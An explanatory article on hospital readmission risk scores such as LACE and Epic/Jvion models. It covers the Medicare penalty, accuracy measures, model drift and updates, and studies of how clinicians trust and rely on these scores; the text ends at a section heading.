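# Hospital readmission prediction tools: how model updates affect doctors' trust and decisions

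## Readmission scores and what it means to update one

A readmission score estimates the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a set time after discharge, usually 30 days. Hospitals calculate the scores around the day of discharge, and doctors, nurses and discharge planners use them to decide who gets extra support at home. Some scores are simple enough for a clinician to add up on paper, while others come from statistical or machine-learning models run in the hospital's electronic record.

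Hospitals and software suppliers update these models by retraining them on data from newer patients, adding information or replacing one model with another. After an update, the same patient can get a different score, and a doctor who has learned from experience when to rely on the old version may misjudge the new one. Bansal and colleagues published the best-known example in 2019. It describes a hypothetical doctor whose readmission model is replaced by a more accurate one, so how often this happens on real wards is an open question.

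### Thirty-day readmissions and the Medicare penalty

In the United States, the definition of a readmission that matters most for hospital budgets comes from Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Medicare is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Under CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, an unplanned return counts if it happens within 30 days of discharge from the first admission, even if the patient goes to a different acute hospital in the scheme or has a different main diagnosis. For example, if a man goes home after a heart attack and comes back three weeks later with pneumonia, his return counts against the hospital that treated the heart attack. CMS leaves out some planned returns.

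The programme began in October 2012. It cuts Medicare payments to hospitals with too many readmissions after a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, bypass surgery, or a planned hip or knee replacement. For each of these, CMS divides the hospital's predicted readmission rate, which reflects its own record, by the rate that an average hospital would have with the same patients. If the hospital's rate is 22% and the average hospital's would be 20%, the ratio is 1.1. CMS calculates this long after the patients have gone home, separately from any score that a doctor sees on the ward. It then compares each hospital with others that treat a similar share of patients who also have full Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The cut is capped at 3% and applies to the base payment for every traditional Medicare stay that year, including stays for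 other conditions.

For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, CMS cut payments to 2,334 hospitals, about 80% of those in the programme, up from 78% a year earlier (Pifer Parduhn, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, 2026). In Connecticut, CMS cut payments to 22 of the 26 hospitals it assessed, by up to 1.69% (EL SOL News, *Veintidós hospitales de CT afrontan recortes en pagos de Medicare*, 2026). A hospital with $50 million of base payments would lose $845,000 at that rate.

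The patients counted toward the penalty are also changing. This year's figures are the first to include people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of all Medicare patients. CMS has shortened the measuring period from three years to two, according to RISE Health's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals*. Readmissions after sepsis will count from fiscal year 2030 under the rule summarised in CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital Prospective* (2026). A hospital that built its score around the current list of conditions may well want to rebuild the score.

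A high score helps the patient only if staff act on it. A nurse may phone a few days after discharge, a pharmacist may review the patient's medicines before they leave, or the hospital may offer a follow-up programme lasting some weeks. EL SOL News describes Connecticut hospitals strengthening such services, including pharmacy support and, at Bristol Health, a dedicated team for discharged patients, though the article does not mention a score. These services take staff time, so a hospital that cannot offer them to everyone needs some way of choosing patients.

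### From point scores to models that read notes

LACE is one of the most widely used point scores. Van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010) developed it in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death or unplanned* to give clinicians an easy way to find patients who might benefit from more intensive care after discharge. They studied 4,812 Canadian patients, fitting a regression to half of them and checking the result on the other half. They predicted death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, a broader outcome than Medicare's.

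LACE stands for length of stay, acute admission, comorbidity and emergency visits. It measures comorbidity, meaning the patient's other illnesses, with the Charlson index, a weighted count of long-term diseases. The points below for length of stay and acute admission come from Medical Algorithms, an online collection of clinical formulas. The example patient is an invented 74-year-old woman who came in through the emergency department with pneumonia and stayed five days.

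| Part | How the points work | This patient | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of stay | 1, 2 or 3 for that many days; 4 for 4–6 days; 5 for 7–13; 7 for 14 or more | 5 days | 4 |
| Acute admission | 3 if the admission was an emergency | Yes | 3 |
| Comorbidity | 1, 2 or 3 for that Charlson score; 5 for 4 or more | Charlson score of 3 | 3 |
| Emergency visits | 1 for each visit in the past six months, up to 4 | 1 visit | 1 |
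| Total | Maximum 19 | | 11 |

Many hospitals treat a score of 10 or more as high risk, so she would qualify for extra help. A sixth day in hospital would not have changed her score, but a seventh would have raised it to 12. The score does not account for whether she lives alone or understands what her tablets are for.

The HOSPITAL score works the same way with seven items: haemoglobin and sodium at discharge, discharge from a cancer service, any procedure during the stay, whether the admission was urgent, the number of admissions in the previous year, and length of stay. Unlike LACE, it needs two blood results but no Charlson index.

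Models built into the electronic record can use far more than seven items, including medicines, laboratory results and past appointments, and the software recalculates the estimate automatically. The doctor typically sees a percentage or a coloured band. Point scores can also run inside the record. *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions as well as the LACE index* (Miller, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) tested LACE at a hospital where the software calculated the score from the patient's visits and diagnoses.

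Other models take the text of clinical notes as input. Notes contain information that the record's structured fields don't capture, such as the fact that a patient's daughter used to help but has moved away. A doctor can check a LACE score in half a minute, but has no comparable way to retrace how a model turned several pages of notes into a risk of 27%.

### AUC, calibration and threshold

Suppose a model gives ten patients readmission risks of 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 25, 35 and 50%. Two of them, those at 12% and 35%, are readmitted.

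AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, two patients were readmitted and eight were not, which makes 16 pairs. The readmitted patient at 35% ranks above seven of the eight, and the one at 12% ranks above three. Ten of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.625.

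Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk are readmitted. The ten risks add up to 200%, or two expected readmissions, and two occurred, so the model is well calibrated by this crude check. A real check needs hundreds of patients, grouped by predicted risk. Halving every risk would leave the patients in the same order, so the AUC would still be 0.625, but the model would be badly calibrated because it would predict only one readmission.

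A threshold is the risk at which the hospital acts. At 30%, it would help two of the ten patients, one of whom comes back. At 10%, it would help eight, including both who come back, though six places would go to people who would have stayed at home anyway. With the halved risks and a threshold of 30%, nobody gets help. A change in a model's risk scores can therefore change who gets help, or leave everyone without it, even if the AUC stays the same.

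Real scores are often about as good as this toy one. Among 359 patients, Miller and colleagues found an AUC of 0.620 for LACE, against 0.684 in the original study. Only 78 patients were readmitted, and the confidence interval runs from 0.521 to 0.718, so the gap may be chance. Doctors and nurses predicting unaided did about as well as the score. The threshold looks like the bigger problem. Readmitted patients averaged 11.3 points and the others 10.1, and the woman with pneumonia falls between them. At least half of the patients who were not readmitted scored 10 or more, so a cut-off of 10 would have marked them as high risk. Miller and colleagues attribute this to their hospital being a referral centre whose patients have many long-term illnesses.

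### Why a model ages

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the patients or records it is now used on. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, traces it to changes in technology, population and behaviour. For example, a hospital may replace its record software, a neighbourhood may gentrify, or news coverage of an illness may lead more people to see a doctor.

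A very small change in the data a model receives can make an update necessary. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system for breast screening. A software update from the supplier of the mammography machines slightly altered the images. The AI model had not changed, but the rate at which women would be recalled for more tests tripled. The remedy was to reset the model's thresholds for the new software.

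Readmission scores can also drift in the three ways Rotalinti and colleagues describe. First, the inputs can shift. Miller and colleagues point out that their LACE scores depended on clinicians completing the list of diagnoses in the record. If a hospital ran a campaign to complete those lists, comorbidity points would go up even if patients were no sicker. Second, readmission can become rarer or more common, which makes the old percentages too high or too low. Third, the relationship between the inputs and readmission can change. If a new home-care service takes on patients after long stays, a long stay no longer predicts readmission as it did when the developers fitted the model.

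### The kinds of update

An update here means any change that alters a model's output for the same patient. Five kinds are common, and they look quite different to doctors.

| Update | What the developers do | What the doctor sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalibration | Rescale the risks to match current readmission rates | Percentages shift (20% becomes 14%, say), but patients stay in the same order |
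| Retraining | Fit the same kind of model to newer patients | The screen looks identical; some patients move up the list and others down |
| New inputs | Add or remove items of information | Patients who used to score alike now differ, perhaps with a new item among the listed reasons |
| New type of model | Replace, say, a point score with a machine-learning model | Points may become percentages, and the breakdown behind them may disappear |
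| New threshold | Move the line for action | The same number, with a flag that appears or vanishes |

A new threshold is the easiest update to explain to staff, but Rotalinti and colleagues count it as a change to the model itself, with a large effect on performance and safety. Retraining is probably the hardest update to notice. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same facts for two matching patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. He calls users' inability to tell why this happened "update opacity". He also points out that the newer output isn't more likely to be correct merely because it is newer. That seems right for the individual patient, since a model can improve on average and still get worse for some people.

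The same puzzle can arise when two hospitals each retrain a shared model on their own patients, because a doctor who works at both will use two versions of it in the same week. Point scores also have versions. LACE+, the successor to LACE, uses more information. In *External validation of the modified LACE+, LACE+, and LACE scores to predict*, Staples, Wiksyk and colleagues tested three variants on patients in British Columbia.

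How often a hospital updates its model depends on its approach. Hatherley distinguishes conventional updating, in which someone fixes the model when a problem comes to light, from dynamic updating, in which staff monitor performance constantly but still change the model in separate steps. In continuous updating, new data routinely feed back into the model. A hospital might send doctors a memo about an occasional replacement, but it is harder to see how it could use a memo to explain a model that is always changing.

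### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a clinician believes or reports about how dependable a model is. Reliance is whether the clinician follows, overrides or ignores its output. The two often don't match. A doctor may think little of LACE and still refer every patient with 10 points to the follow-up programme because hospital policy requires it. Another may think well of the score but hardly look at it because she knows her patients. Studying the first doctor would take both a questionnaire, to measure her trust, and a log of referrals, to measure her reliance.

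Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding or ignoring it when it is right. Rotalinti and colleagues give an invented example of over-reliance, in which a program that analyzes speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease misclassifies patients with unfamiliar accents. Some clinicians accept its result even though standard memory tests contradict it.

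A readmission score can be right or wrong for one patient only once a threshold turns the percentage into a yes or a no, and the result depends on the threshold the hospital chose. A patient with a 50% score who is not readmitted does not show that the model erred, since half of all such patients should stay at home. Suppose a patient with a 12% score is readmitted. If the threshold is 30%, the model missed him, and a doctor who sent him home without a follow-up call because of his low score relied on the model too much. If the threshold is 10%, the model correctly flagged him, and a doctor who skipped the call relied on it too little.

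## How doctors have used readmission scores in hospitals

An update can mislead a doctor only if the doctor was using the old score. Researchers have compared doctors' own predictions with readmission scores, and several hospitals have made a score part of their daily work and published what happened to their readmission rates. These studies contain much less about what individual doctors did when they saw a score.

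### Doctors, nurses and LACE

Miller and colleagues tested LACE on 359 general-medicine patients and asked the staff caring for each patient to estimate the chance of readmission, from 0 to 100%. The AUC was 0.689 for attendings (senior doctors in American hospitals), 0.641 for residents (qualified doctors still in training), 0.628 for nurses and 0.620 for LACE. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this order could easily be due to chance.

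The staff also overestimated the risk of readmission. Attendings' estimates averaged about 35% across all the patients they rated, but only 22% of patients were readmitted. Residents and nurses overestimated by similar amounts.

A score that is no more accurate than a doctor can still help if it draws on something the doctor has missed. Miller and colleagues tested this by combining LACE scores with each group's estimates in a regression. Among patients whom residents had rated equally risky, the odds of readmission rose by 10% with each extra LACE point. Suppose a resident rates two patients the same, but one has four more LACE points. If the patient with the lower score has a 20% risk of readmission, the other's risk would be about 27%.

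The increase per LACE point was 10% for both residents and nurses, and 8% for attendings. Only the residents' result was statistically significant, and Miller and colleagues conclude that LACE adds something to the judgement of inexperienced clinicians but not of experienced ones. The differences between the groups are too small to support that conclusion. The study had estimates from nurses for only 242 patients, against 336 from residents, so an effect of the same size was harder to detect among nurses. The results are about equally consistent with LACE adding a little to everyone's judgement.

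Miller and colleagues also don't say whether staff could see the LACE score before giving their own estimates, so the two sets of predictions may not have been independent.

### A blind comparison at Parkland

In *Man vs. Machine*, Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021) asked 106 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors, at Parkland Hospital, a large public hospital in Dallas, to rate patients' readmission risk from 1 to 5 on the day of discharge. The researchers ran a 24-item model on the same 1,183 hospital stays only after the clinicians had given their ratings. The model used information such as the patient's age, insurance, past visits, illnesses, blood results and vital signs. In an earlier study of 164 patients that the paper cites, hospital staff and a standard risk tool had both predicted readmission poorly, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.59 for staff and 0.56 for the tool.

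At Parkland, the doctors and the model both scored 0.66, but they made different kinds of errors. To compare them as yes-or-no predictions, the researchers counted a doctor's rating of 4 or 5 and the top two of the model's five risk bands as high risk.

| | Doctors | Model | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Share of readmitted patients rated high risk | 43.9% | 75.2% | 65.5% |
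| Share of other patients rated low risk | 79.0% | 48.9% | 66.7% |

With these cut-offs, the doctors rated about a quarter of patients as high risk, while the model rated more than half as high risk. Part of the difference comes from the researchers' choice of cut-offs, since a higher one for the model would have made its errors more like the doctors'. Even so, of the 246 stays followed by a readmission, the model flagged about 100 that the doctors had rated low, and the doctors flagged about 23 that the model had missed.

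The combined column comes from a regression that used both the doctors' and the model's predictions, so the doctors and the model must each have had some information that the other lacked. The regression weighed the two predictions with an equation, but a doctor who sees the model's output has to decide case by case whether to change her own prediction, and she may change it for the wrong patients. Doctors using the model could therefore score higher or lower than 0.70.

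The Parkland results suggest that doctors wouldn't gain much by relying on the model when they feel unsure, because the model also did worse on those patients. When doctors had little confidence in their prediction, their AUC was 0.59 and the model's was 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they were confident, both had an AUC of 0.70.

A doctor might overrule the model when a patient's problems are mainly social, since the record captures those poorly. Nguyen and colleagues had expected doctors to predict readmissions better than the model for this reason. For 296 stays, the doctors thought the most likely cause of a readmission was a social problem, mental illness or substance use. The model ranked these patients' risk slightly better than the doctors did, so even a reasonable rule for when to overrule a score can be wrong.

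### Machine-learning models against physicians

A newer preprint, *Predicting 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Using Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), compares trained machine-learning models, off-the-shelf commercial large language models, and physicians. All of them predicted death and readmission from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. The trained models did best. Every method predicted death better than readmission, even though only 3% of the patients died and 21.1% were readmitted.

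The physicians in this test had only a written summary of each patient, whereas the Parkland doctors were treating the patients they rated. A doctor on the ward may know that a patient has nobody to collect her prescriptions, even if it isn't in her records. The result is therefore good evidence about predictions made from summaries, but weaker evidence about whether a model would predict readmission better than the patient's own doctor.

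None of the methods achieved a Matthews correlation coefficient above 0.8, the level that the preprint defines as reliable enough for clinical use. This coefficient summarises yes-or-no predictions in one number, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The threshold is very demanding for readmissions. Figures published by Nguyen and colleagues give coefficients of about 0.21 for the Parkland doctors and about 0.20 for the model, yet both could still tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Of the patients the doctors rated high risk, 35% were readmitted, compared with 16% of the rest.

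Cook and co-authors studied a narrower group, patients who had received a solid-organ transplant. They surveyed medical providers online and found that their predictions of 30-day readmission were less accurate than those of a machine-learning algorithm built on data from a large American hospital. The experts mostly treated risk as rising by the same amount with each extra unit of a measurement, while the algorithm also picked up nonlinear relationships. As at Parkland, a model that combined human and machine predictions could do better than either alone.

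Hospitals have also deployed models that process free text. NYU Langone, a New York health system, reports that researchers tested a language model on five prediction tasks, including 30-day readmission, and deployed it in real time. A model can run like this for months without changing any patient's care, so its accuracy doesn't show how much staff rely on it. To learn that, a hospital has to give staff the score and a way to act on it.

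### Heart failure at Parkland

Parkland had used readmission scores for heart-failure patients several years before Nguyen and colleagues surveyed its doctors. The programme's model used 29 clinical, social, behavioural and healthcare-use factors, according to the Commonwealth Fund, the foundation that supported the study. Each day, software used data from electronic records to sort everyone admitted with heart failure by risk. Patients at the highest risk then received extra help, including a call from a nurse, case management and a cardiology appointment, according to HealthExec's *Study*. The hospital relied largely on existing staff.

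I.M. Matters' *EMR-based risk stratification plus increased support for highest-risk patients improves readmission rates* (2013) compares admissions before and after the programme began, over two years from December 2008. Of 834 heart-failure admissions before the programme, 26.2% led to a readmission within 30 days, to any hospital and for any cause, compared with 21.2% of 913 afterwards. Readmissions did not change significantly among patients with heart attacks or pneumonia, who served as controls, which makes it less likely that a hospital-wide change explains the fall.

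The size of the effect is harder to believe, because the fall amounts to about 45 fewer readmissions and only 228 patients received the extra help. If the programme caused the whole fall, it prevented about one readmission for every five patients helped. Even if half of those patients would otherwise have been readmitted, the programme would have had to prevent about two in five of those readmissions. A rough confidence interval for the fall runs from about 9 to about 82 readmissions, so the real benefit may well have been much smaller than 45.

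The 228 patients were a quarter of those admitted after the programme began. This share measures how widely the hospital acted on the score, but not how often doctors agreed with it. In a programme like this, a nurse can call a patient because of the software's ranking even if the ward doctor has no opinion of it.

### Purple dots in La Crosse

*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Mayo Clinic's hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, introduced a machine-learning tool from the company Jvion in September 2018. After a two-month settling-in period, the researchers measured readmissions from November 2018 to April 2019.

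Early each morning, the tool produced a report on every high-risk patient on the general wards. The report gave a risk category, the factors behind it and suggestions from a list of 26, such as referring the patient to a dietitian or writing a plan for managing pain. Each of these patients had a purple dot beside their name on the ward whiteboard. Staff discussed the suggestions at a daily meeting, and discharge planners contacted the physicians each day to go through them. Staff complained that the suggestions were too generic, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues think the tool was most useful for picking out patients for the team to discuss.

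The tool ran on a separate website because the hospital couldn't build it into the patient record at the time. A doctor could learn from the whiteboard or a planner's call that a patient was high risk, without opening the tool. On the whiteboard, a patient just over the threshold looked the same as one far above it. If an update had cut a patient's risk from 70% to 45%, and both scores were above the threshold, the dot would not have changed. A small change that moved a patient across the threshold would have been visible to everyone.

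The reported readmission rate at La Crosse was 8.1% during the pilot, down from 11.4% in the same six months of the previous year. At three similar Mayo hospitals without the tool, it fell from 9.3% to 8.8%. Romero-Brufau and colleagues subtract this 0.5-point fall from La Crosse's 3.3-point fall to get a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the original rate. However, their results by risk group are inconsistent with this overall figure.

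| Patients | Hospital stays in the pilot | Readmitted, year before | Readmitted, pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 611 | 43% | 34% |
| Low risk | 1,849 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| All, as reported | 2,460 | 11.4% | 8.1% |

Of 611 patients, 34% is about 208 readmissions, and 6.1% of the other 1,849 is about 113. That makes 321 readmissions in 2,460 stays, or 13%, which is higher than the rate a year earlier. The overall rate may include admissions that the tool did not assess, but Romero-Brufau and colleagues don't reconcile the figures. Until someone does, the 25% reduction is doubtful. Even so, the La Crosse entry in *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, lists decreasing readmission rates, "especially for high-risk subgroups".

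### A phone app for lung disease

*An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* describes Re-Admit, a smartphone app for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The app feeds four pieces of information from the hospital's data system into a neural network, then shows the patient's percentile rank. Patients receive help based on the score.

A patient at the 90th percentile of readmission risk has a higher score than 90% of the patients used for comparison, but the percentile doesn't show whether her chance of readmission is 15% or 50%. Recalibrating a model that reports percentiles could therefore halve every patient's estimated risk without changing any percentile.

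In 2015 and 2016, before the app was introduced, 73 of 847 admissions (8.6%) led to a readmission. From January 2017 to July 2020, 111 of 1,778 did (6.2%). The low-risk group's rate barely changed, from 3.9% to 3.6%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the high-risk group, where 15.2% of patients were readmitted before the app was introduced.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

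In all three programmes, the researchers compared one period with another, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the result. For example, the last months of the lung-disease figures are from the first wave of Covid-19, when many people were avoiding hospitals. A low p-value means that a fall of that size would rarely happen by chance, but it doesn't show whether the score caused the fall.

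At La Crosse, the readmission rate seems to have been falling before the hospital began using the tool. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give a rate of 11.4% for November 2017 to April 2018, and 10.8% for November 2017 to August 2018. If the hospital admitted about the same number of patients each month, the rate from May to August would have been about 9.9%. Part of that early drop may be seasonal, but the fall from 9.9% to 8.1% is a little over half as large as the fall the researchers report.

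Hospitals are also likely to start a programme after a period of high readmissions. Suppose a hospital's readmission rate varies by chance between 9% and 11%. If managers buy a risk tool after a year at 11%, the rate will probably fall the next year whether or not the tool works. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. La Crosse began with a higher rate than the three comparison hospitals, so its rate had more room to fall. The comparison accounts for changes that affected all four hospitals, but it can't rule out regression to the mean at La Crosse.

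Each hospital also introduced a score and extra help at the same time, so if readmissions really did fall, the nurses' calls may be the reason. The calls might have worked just as well for patients chosen in another way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals with few resources could instead ask the doctor a single question about the patient's risk. None of the three programmes ran a fair test of its score, which would give the same help to two groups of patients, with software choosing one group and doctors the other.

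Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that other improvement projects may have contributed to their result, and that they can't separate the effect of the risk prediction from that of the suggestions. They propose a trial that randomly assigns whole groups of patients to the tool. With enough wards or hospitals, unusually bad years and other improvement projects would affect both sides of the trial about equally. The trial would still test the prediction and the suggestions together unless both sides offered the same suggestions.

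### How often clinicians followed the score

The headline results from Parkland, La Crosse and the lung-disease app don't show how often clinicians followed, overrode or ignored the score. The La Crosse paper describes the daily routine in detail, but doesn't report how many of the 611 high-risk stays led to a change in care, or how often staff gave extra help to patients without a dot.

Counting how often doctors accept or reject a score's picks matters because two hospitals can have the same readmission rate but rely on the score very differently. For example, a score might flag 100 patients at each of two hospitals. At the first, staff help all 100. At the second, doctors reject 40 of them and choose 40 others, so they also help 100. If an update then replaces 30 names on the list, the first hospital will help 30 different people. Doctors at the second may reject some of the new names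 and still help some of the patients who were dropped. They may also misjudge the new list, because they learned from the old list which names to reject.

To tell these hospitals apart, researchers would need to log four things for each patient: the score, whether the doctor saw it, what she had planned beforehand, and what she did next. The plan is the easiest to leave out, but without it researchers can't tell whether a doctor who refers a high-risk patient for a home visit is following the score or had already decided before she saw it.

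It is also hard for doctors to learn from experience when a readmission score is likely to be wrong. A patient may be readmitted up to a month later, perhaps to another hospital. Clinicians surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues rated a median of 10 patients each, about two of whom would have returned. The model rated as low risk only 61 patients who later returned, or about one in every 19 stays. A doctor would need to follow hundreds of discharges to notice that the model tended to miss, say, younger patients with kidney disease. Extra help makes errors even harder to recognize, since a patient who stays at home may have been low risk all along or may have benefited from a nurse's call.

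Doctors may therefore have only a vague understanding of how a readmission score behaves, which leaves little for an update to disrupt. Where the score feeds a whiteboard or a call list, an update would more immediately affect which patients get help and how much work the staff have. This is an inference from how these programmes worked, because no change of model during use was reported for any of them. Jvion had trained the La Crosse tool on patients from other hospitals and adjusted it with two years of local data, but Romero-Brufau and colleagues mention no further change during the pilot. The Parkland study used one published model, and the results for the lung-disease app are presented as coming from a single, unchanged model.

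The La Crosse staff may have worked from a longer list of high-risk patients than the developers had planned. The developers set the tool to flag the riskiest 20% of patients, but it flagged 25% during the pilot. For the year before the pilot, the overall readmission rate of 11.4% and the rates in the two risk groups imply that about 17% of patients were high risk. The patients may have been sicker during the pilot, or the data reaching the tool may have changed.

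## What clinicians say about trusting a risk score

Doctors get so little feedback on a readmission score's errors that they probably base their trust in it on something other than its track record. Researchers have asked clinicians what makes them trust a risk score, though mostly about scores for other outcomes, such as death after surgery. The answers matter when a model is updated because some reasons for trusting a score still hold after the change, while others apply only to the version the clinician knew.

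### The Duke workshops

In November 2017, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a readmission score made by Epic, its electronic records supplier. The score runs from 0 to 100 and appears in the patient's record in red, yellow or green. Use later declined, and many staff no longer knew the score existed. To find out why, Sperber, Haas and colleagues held three workshops with case managers, therapists and resident doctors, who helped draw diagrams of what had encouraged or discouraged use of the score (*Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, 2026).

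Clinicians said they came across many scores and wanted to use those with proven benefits. One resident complained that there was no evidence this score made a difference. A physician had time only for scores that affected the decision at hand, and a physical therapist wanted to know whether the factors behind the score were related to discharge.

The case managers looked at the score less for a different reason. At first, a red alert prompted them to question a patient in more depth. Over time they learned which characteristics went with a red alert and began looking for those themselves; one said, "now we know what we're looking for".

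A case manager who learned from the score which questions to ask may stop looking at it, but she still relies on the version she learned from. Suppose a retrained model gives less weight to the number of medicines and more to recent emergency visits. She would keep asking the same questions even though the colours on the screen had changed. If she never looks at the new version, its errors can't mislead her, but she won't benefit from its improvements either. In a log of who opened the score, she would appear to be ignoring it.

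Sperber and colleagues also turned the diagrams into a simulation. It multiplies three numbers to calculate the readmissions avoided: the share of alerts that get attention from trained staff, the share of discharges with a red alert, and the effectiveness of acting on one. If 80% of staff are trained and they look at the score in half of discharges, 40% of alerts get attention. If 15% of discharges have a red alert and acting on one always prevents a readmission, the readmission rate then falls by 6 percentage points. As the rate nears Medicare's target, the penalty shrinks, managers lose interest, and both training and staff attention decline.

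In the first run, the hospital trained people within a month, lost only 1% of staff a month and had no false alarms. Readmissions fell quickly, but interest waned as they neared the target. In the second run, competing priorities such as a pandemic distracted managers, so fewer staff learned to use the score and readmissions fell less. The third run kept those priorities, but staff needed to see only 3.5 avoided readmissions a month, instead of 100, before they believed in the tool. Staff then stayed interested even after managers had stopped paying attention, and readmissions fell below the target.

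The simulation shows that the staff's explanation is coherent, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is true, because the researchers chose the settings and haven't calibrated the model yet. The third run's setting looks optimistic for readmissions, since workshop participants said they rarely saw the results of their own discharges. The simulation also assumes that the score never changes. If training lapses as it did at Duke, there may be nobody left to explain a new version.

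### The La Crosse staff survey

Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020), the researchers behind the purple-dot programme at La Crosse, describe a staff survey in *What's in a name?*. They emailed 146 people involved with the readmission tool, and 56 replied, including 28 nurses and nine physicians. They asked how far respondents agreed with six statements about artificial intelligence, such as that they were excited about how it could help with their job. For some respondents, chosen at random, the statements said "augmented human intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but this made no detectable difference to the answers.

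The published results combine these 56 people's answers with those of 37 people who were trying out a diabetes tool in local clinics. About a third were excited about AI, and about a third thought it wouldn't understand their job well enough to help. Only 14 of 87 agreed that they routinely used AI at work, even though they were taking part in a trial of two AI tools. The project team had introduced the tools as "predictive analytics" or "cognitive computing", so a nurse who discussed the purple-dot patients every morning may not have thought of that as using AI.

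None of the six statements was about the accuracy of the readmission score. The survey therefore measures attitudes to AI in general, which an update to one score might not affect.

### Agreement with the clinician's own view

Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians, eight of them nurses, at two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. All had used CONCERN, a tool that warns when a patient may be about to deteriorate, for one to six months. It uses nurses' records, including how often they check vital signs and what they write in their notes, and shows each patient's risk as green, yellow or red.

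The clinicians mostly judged CONCERN's accuracy by comparing the colour it showed with their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when the two matched, and one nurse said she would trust it less if it showed green for a patient she was worried about. Clinicians who treated the colour as one piece of information among many were less bothered by a mismatch. Nobody asked for a measure of accuracy, but when the interviewer raised the idea, they said one would be helpful.

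Doctors can compare a readmission score with their own impression immediately, while the outcome can take a month. But this comparison counts against a score when it provides information they didn't have. The Parkland model's most useful flags were for readmitted patients whom the doctors had rated low risk, and each flag would have looked like a mistake on the day of discharge. A doctor who judged the score by agreement would trust it less if an update found more of these patients, and more if the update simply copied her own judgement.

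Some nurses also said they had changed, or would change, what they recorded so that CONCERN would reflect their concern about a patient. One worried that she was putting comments in the wrong boxes. These nurses were forming an idea of which entries turn a patient yellow or red. An update that gave more weight to other parts of the record could make that idea wrong without any visible change on the screen. The same could happen with a readmission model that reads clinical notes.

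### Knowing what goes into the score

Schwartz and colleagues based their interviews on a framework in which a system is understandable if users feel they can form a mental model of it and predict what it will do. Clinicians wanted to know how CONCERN worked in general and why a particular patient's risk colour had changed. Many wanted to see the one value that caused the change, but a machine-learning model's output may not have a single cause.

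*Barriers and Enablers for Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Tool* reports similar requests from people interviewed about a planned readmission tool for heart failure. They wanted the model to use all the relevant data, have thresholds based on scientific literature, and show the reasons for each patient's risk. They also wanted to be able to check its performance themselves.

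In Singapore, a lack of information about the inputs undermined trust in a model already in routine use. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians about CARES-ML, which Singapore General Hospital has used since 2023 to predict death within 30 days of surgery and intensive-care stays of more than 24 hours. The interviewees thought the model was promising for ambiguous cases but would add little in routine ones. The benefit in ambiguous cases may not extend to predicting readmissions, because the Parkland model did worse on the patients doctors were unsure about.

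Clinicians who trust a score because they know its inputs can easily keep trusting it after the model is retrained, because the listed factors can stay the same while their weights change. They may feel they understand the score as well as before, even though their understanding is out of date.

### Proof that the score works

Clinicians in several of these studies wanted evidence from outside their own experience. In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians, mostly liver specialists, about the VOCAL-Penn score, which estimates the risk of death and worsening liver disease after surgery in patients with cirrhosis. One clinician trusted its predictions because it was more accurate than the older Mayo risk score, and another became more confident after seeing that it had worked in other health systems.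 One participant wanted more validation in women, because the developers built the score using data from US military veterans, most of whom are men.

The clinicians using CONCERN valued published studies too, but one physician said that a colleague's story of catching a deteriorating patient in time would also be very persuasive. Clinicians in Singapore saw the shortage of evidence that CARES-ML improved patients' outcomes as a drawback. The hospital had reported accuracy of over 90% in its own tests, according to Healthcare IT News' *Singapore General Hospital assesses patients’ surgery risk using predictive AI*, but accurate predictions do not necessarily improve outcomes.

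A validation study tests one version of a model. If the developers retrain the model, the study's findings may no longer apply, but the score keeps its name and probably its reputation. A doctor who trusts the score because of a paper she read three years ago would keep trusting it unless someone told her about the update, even if the new version did worse on her patients.

The comparison between VOCAL-Penn and the Mayo score is the closest any of these clinicians came to describing a move to a more accurate model. But the Mayo calculator is still online, so a doctor can run both scores for the same patient and see where they differ, which she usually can't do when a hospital replaces the model in its electronic record system.

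### Alerts that hospitalists could reject

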